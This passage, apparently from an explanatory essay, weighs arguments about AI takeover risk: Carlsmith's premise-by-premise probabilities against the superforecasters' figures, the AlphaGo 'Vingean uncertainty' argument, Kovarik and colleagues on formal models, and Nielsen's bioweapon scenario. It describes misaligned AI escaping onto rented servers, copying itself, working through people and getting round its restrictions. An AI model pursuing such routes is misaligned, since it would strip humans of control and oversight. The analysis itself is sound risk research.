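Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He didn't say which premises had changed, but the changes could be small, since adding 6 to 12 points to each of the first five doubles the result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood.

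He also tried to check whether using six stages had biased the answer. A version with three premises again gave about 5 percent, but this is a weak check because he had made the two sets of numbers consistent. He points out that using fewer premises is also risky, since a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

The superforecasters' answers show that it matters how a question is split and worded. Multiplying their median estimates for the premises gives 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate was 1 percent. This is what one would expect if splitting the question lowers the answer, though the median for each premise may come from a different person, so the product may not match anybody's view. The superforecasters also put the chance of the systems in the first premise at 80 percent, but the chance of artificial general intelligence by the same year at only 40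 percent. Carlsmith wasn't sure that the difference between the two definitions justified such a large gap.

Multiplying the table's probabilities for only the first four premises gives 14 percent for Carlsmith and 10 percent for the superforecasters, so they nearly agree about the chance of a trillion dollars of damage. They disagree much more about whether such damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record may not help.

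These figures cover misaligned AI that gains power by any means, including AI that never leaves its developer's servers, so none of them is an estimate for the sabotage scenario. They leave out people who deliberately use AI to do harm, and attacks that kill a great many people without permanently disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith says the superforecasters' written arguments didn't move him much, although their lower estimates made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. The Forecasting Research Institute found a much wider gap when it brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Another story about an AI attacking through scattered computers would probably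 do little to close that gap.

### The stronger player

When critics attack the details of a takeover story, its supporters can reply that people should expect a superintelligence to win even though nobody can describe how. A beginner who plays Go against the program AlphaGo can be sure of losing but can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could predict them would play equally well. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

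If a superintelligence did have a way to win, people might well fail to think of it in advance, which is a good reason not to demand a complete plan. But confidence that AlphaGo will win comes from its record in a game that both players start on nearly equal terms. Under Go's handicap system, the weaker player starts with extra stones, and with enough of them a beginner can beat a champion. In noughts and crosses, a careful player never loses, however clever the opponent.

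The argument therefore works only if a winning move exists from the AI's starting position. An escaped AI with a few rented servers starts with a very large handicap. Greater intelligence could make up for some of it, but the Go comparison can't show how much.

Nintil is sceptical of the strongest version of the argument. Someone in the tenth century could not have imagined air conditioning, because it relies on physics that nobody knew then. People today know the relevant physics far better, so they can rule out some plans and foresee the main steps of others, such as acquiring resources and eventually directing people or building robots. Nintil makes an exception for software, where hackers have taken over phones through an old image format few people would have thought dangerous. The Zero Energy tests support that exception, but they don't show that equally surprising moves exist in a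 laboratory or a society.

If supporters always reply to a failed plan by saying the AI would have found another, no failed plan can count against their argument. Yudkowsky's 2008 story has the same problem. To make the argument testable, supporters would have to say in advance what would make them less confident, such as a kind of safeguard that capable models keep failing to get past.

### Could a mathematical model settle it?

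Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would need to test the common argument that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true.

The argument starts with a simpler dispute, in which Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model used to test Bob's objection can be wrong about many things, but it has to include the Moon's motion.

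A model of the argument about AI must meet more demanding conditions. The argument is about how harm arises from a badly specified goal, so harm can't simply be listed among the AI's possible actions. In the model, the AI must be able to change or take apart almost anything around it, and it must be possible for humanity to die out. The AI must also have some way around its restrictions, such as working through people, making copies of itself or doing something its designers did not foresee.

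By this standard, Russell's coffee robot is too simple. Russell lets the robot disable the person, so the example shows why a robot might choose that option but not how a real machine would come to have it.

Every condition makes a model harder to solve. The real world meets all of them, but nobody can calculate the best strategy for an AI in the real world. The toy problems researchers can solve leave out what the argument is about. Testing the argument by experiment might require building a powerful AI, which could itself cause the catastrophe. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current science may be unable to determine whether the risk of extinction from AI is real.

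If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the lack of a convincing model isn't evidence of safety, and a toy model that ends in disaster isn't good evidence of danger. But their analysis assumes an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. Much of the sabotage scenario involves weaker systems and smaller harms, which researchers can test more safely. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest splitting the question into smaller problems, as researchers have already done by testing self-replication, hacking and help for novices separately. Such tests can improve the estimates for individual links, but they don't measure how closely the links depend on one another. That dependence made the difference between 12 and 37 percent in the earlier example.

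### Finding the assumptions

A story can be useful even if it convinces nobody. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent AI for help with a biological weapon. Nielsen says he doesn't intend the scenario to persuade anyone, and uses it to work through objections: the AI would refuse, the information is already public, hardly anyone wants to end the world, and existing institutions would prevent it. The replies show what each side assumes about AI's future abilities. People who expect those abilities to level off soon have little reason to worry about the story, while those who expect AI to match a team of brilliant scientists have to rely on safeguards.

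Nielsen also thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and mistakenly dismiss every other catastrophic risk from AI along with it. His story needs no rogue AI, because the cultist supplies the motive.

Relying on a single story can also distort policy. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure that helps in one scenario may make another worse. A government that fears an escaped AI might restrict open models and limit access to the most capable systems, while one that fears a few people will use AI to gain too much power has a reason to spread access more widely. A government that has heard only the sabotage story might therefore increase the second danger without noticing.

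Some assumptions are specific enough to check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's broad premises with narrower claims, such as whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and can tell training from real use. Researchers can test current models for these abilities, but they can't test the permanent disempowerment of humanity by experiment.

Readers who answered MIRI's request in 2014 checked some of each other's claims. One suggested that an AI might gain power legally by running a business such as Google, which supposedly controlled a very large share of the world's computing resources. Others looked up the company's revenue, spending and electricity use. One estimated that Google had about 2 to 3 percent of the world's servers, or perhaps 4, and a defender of the original claim admitted that it was overstated.
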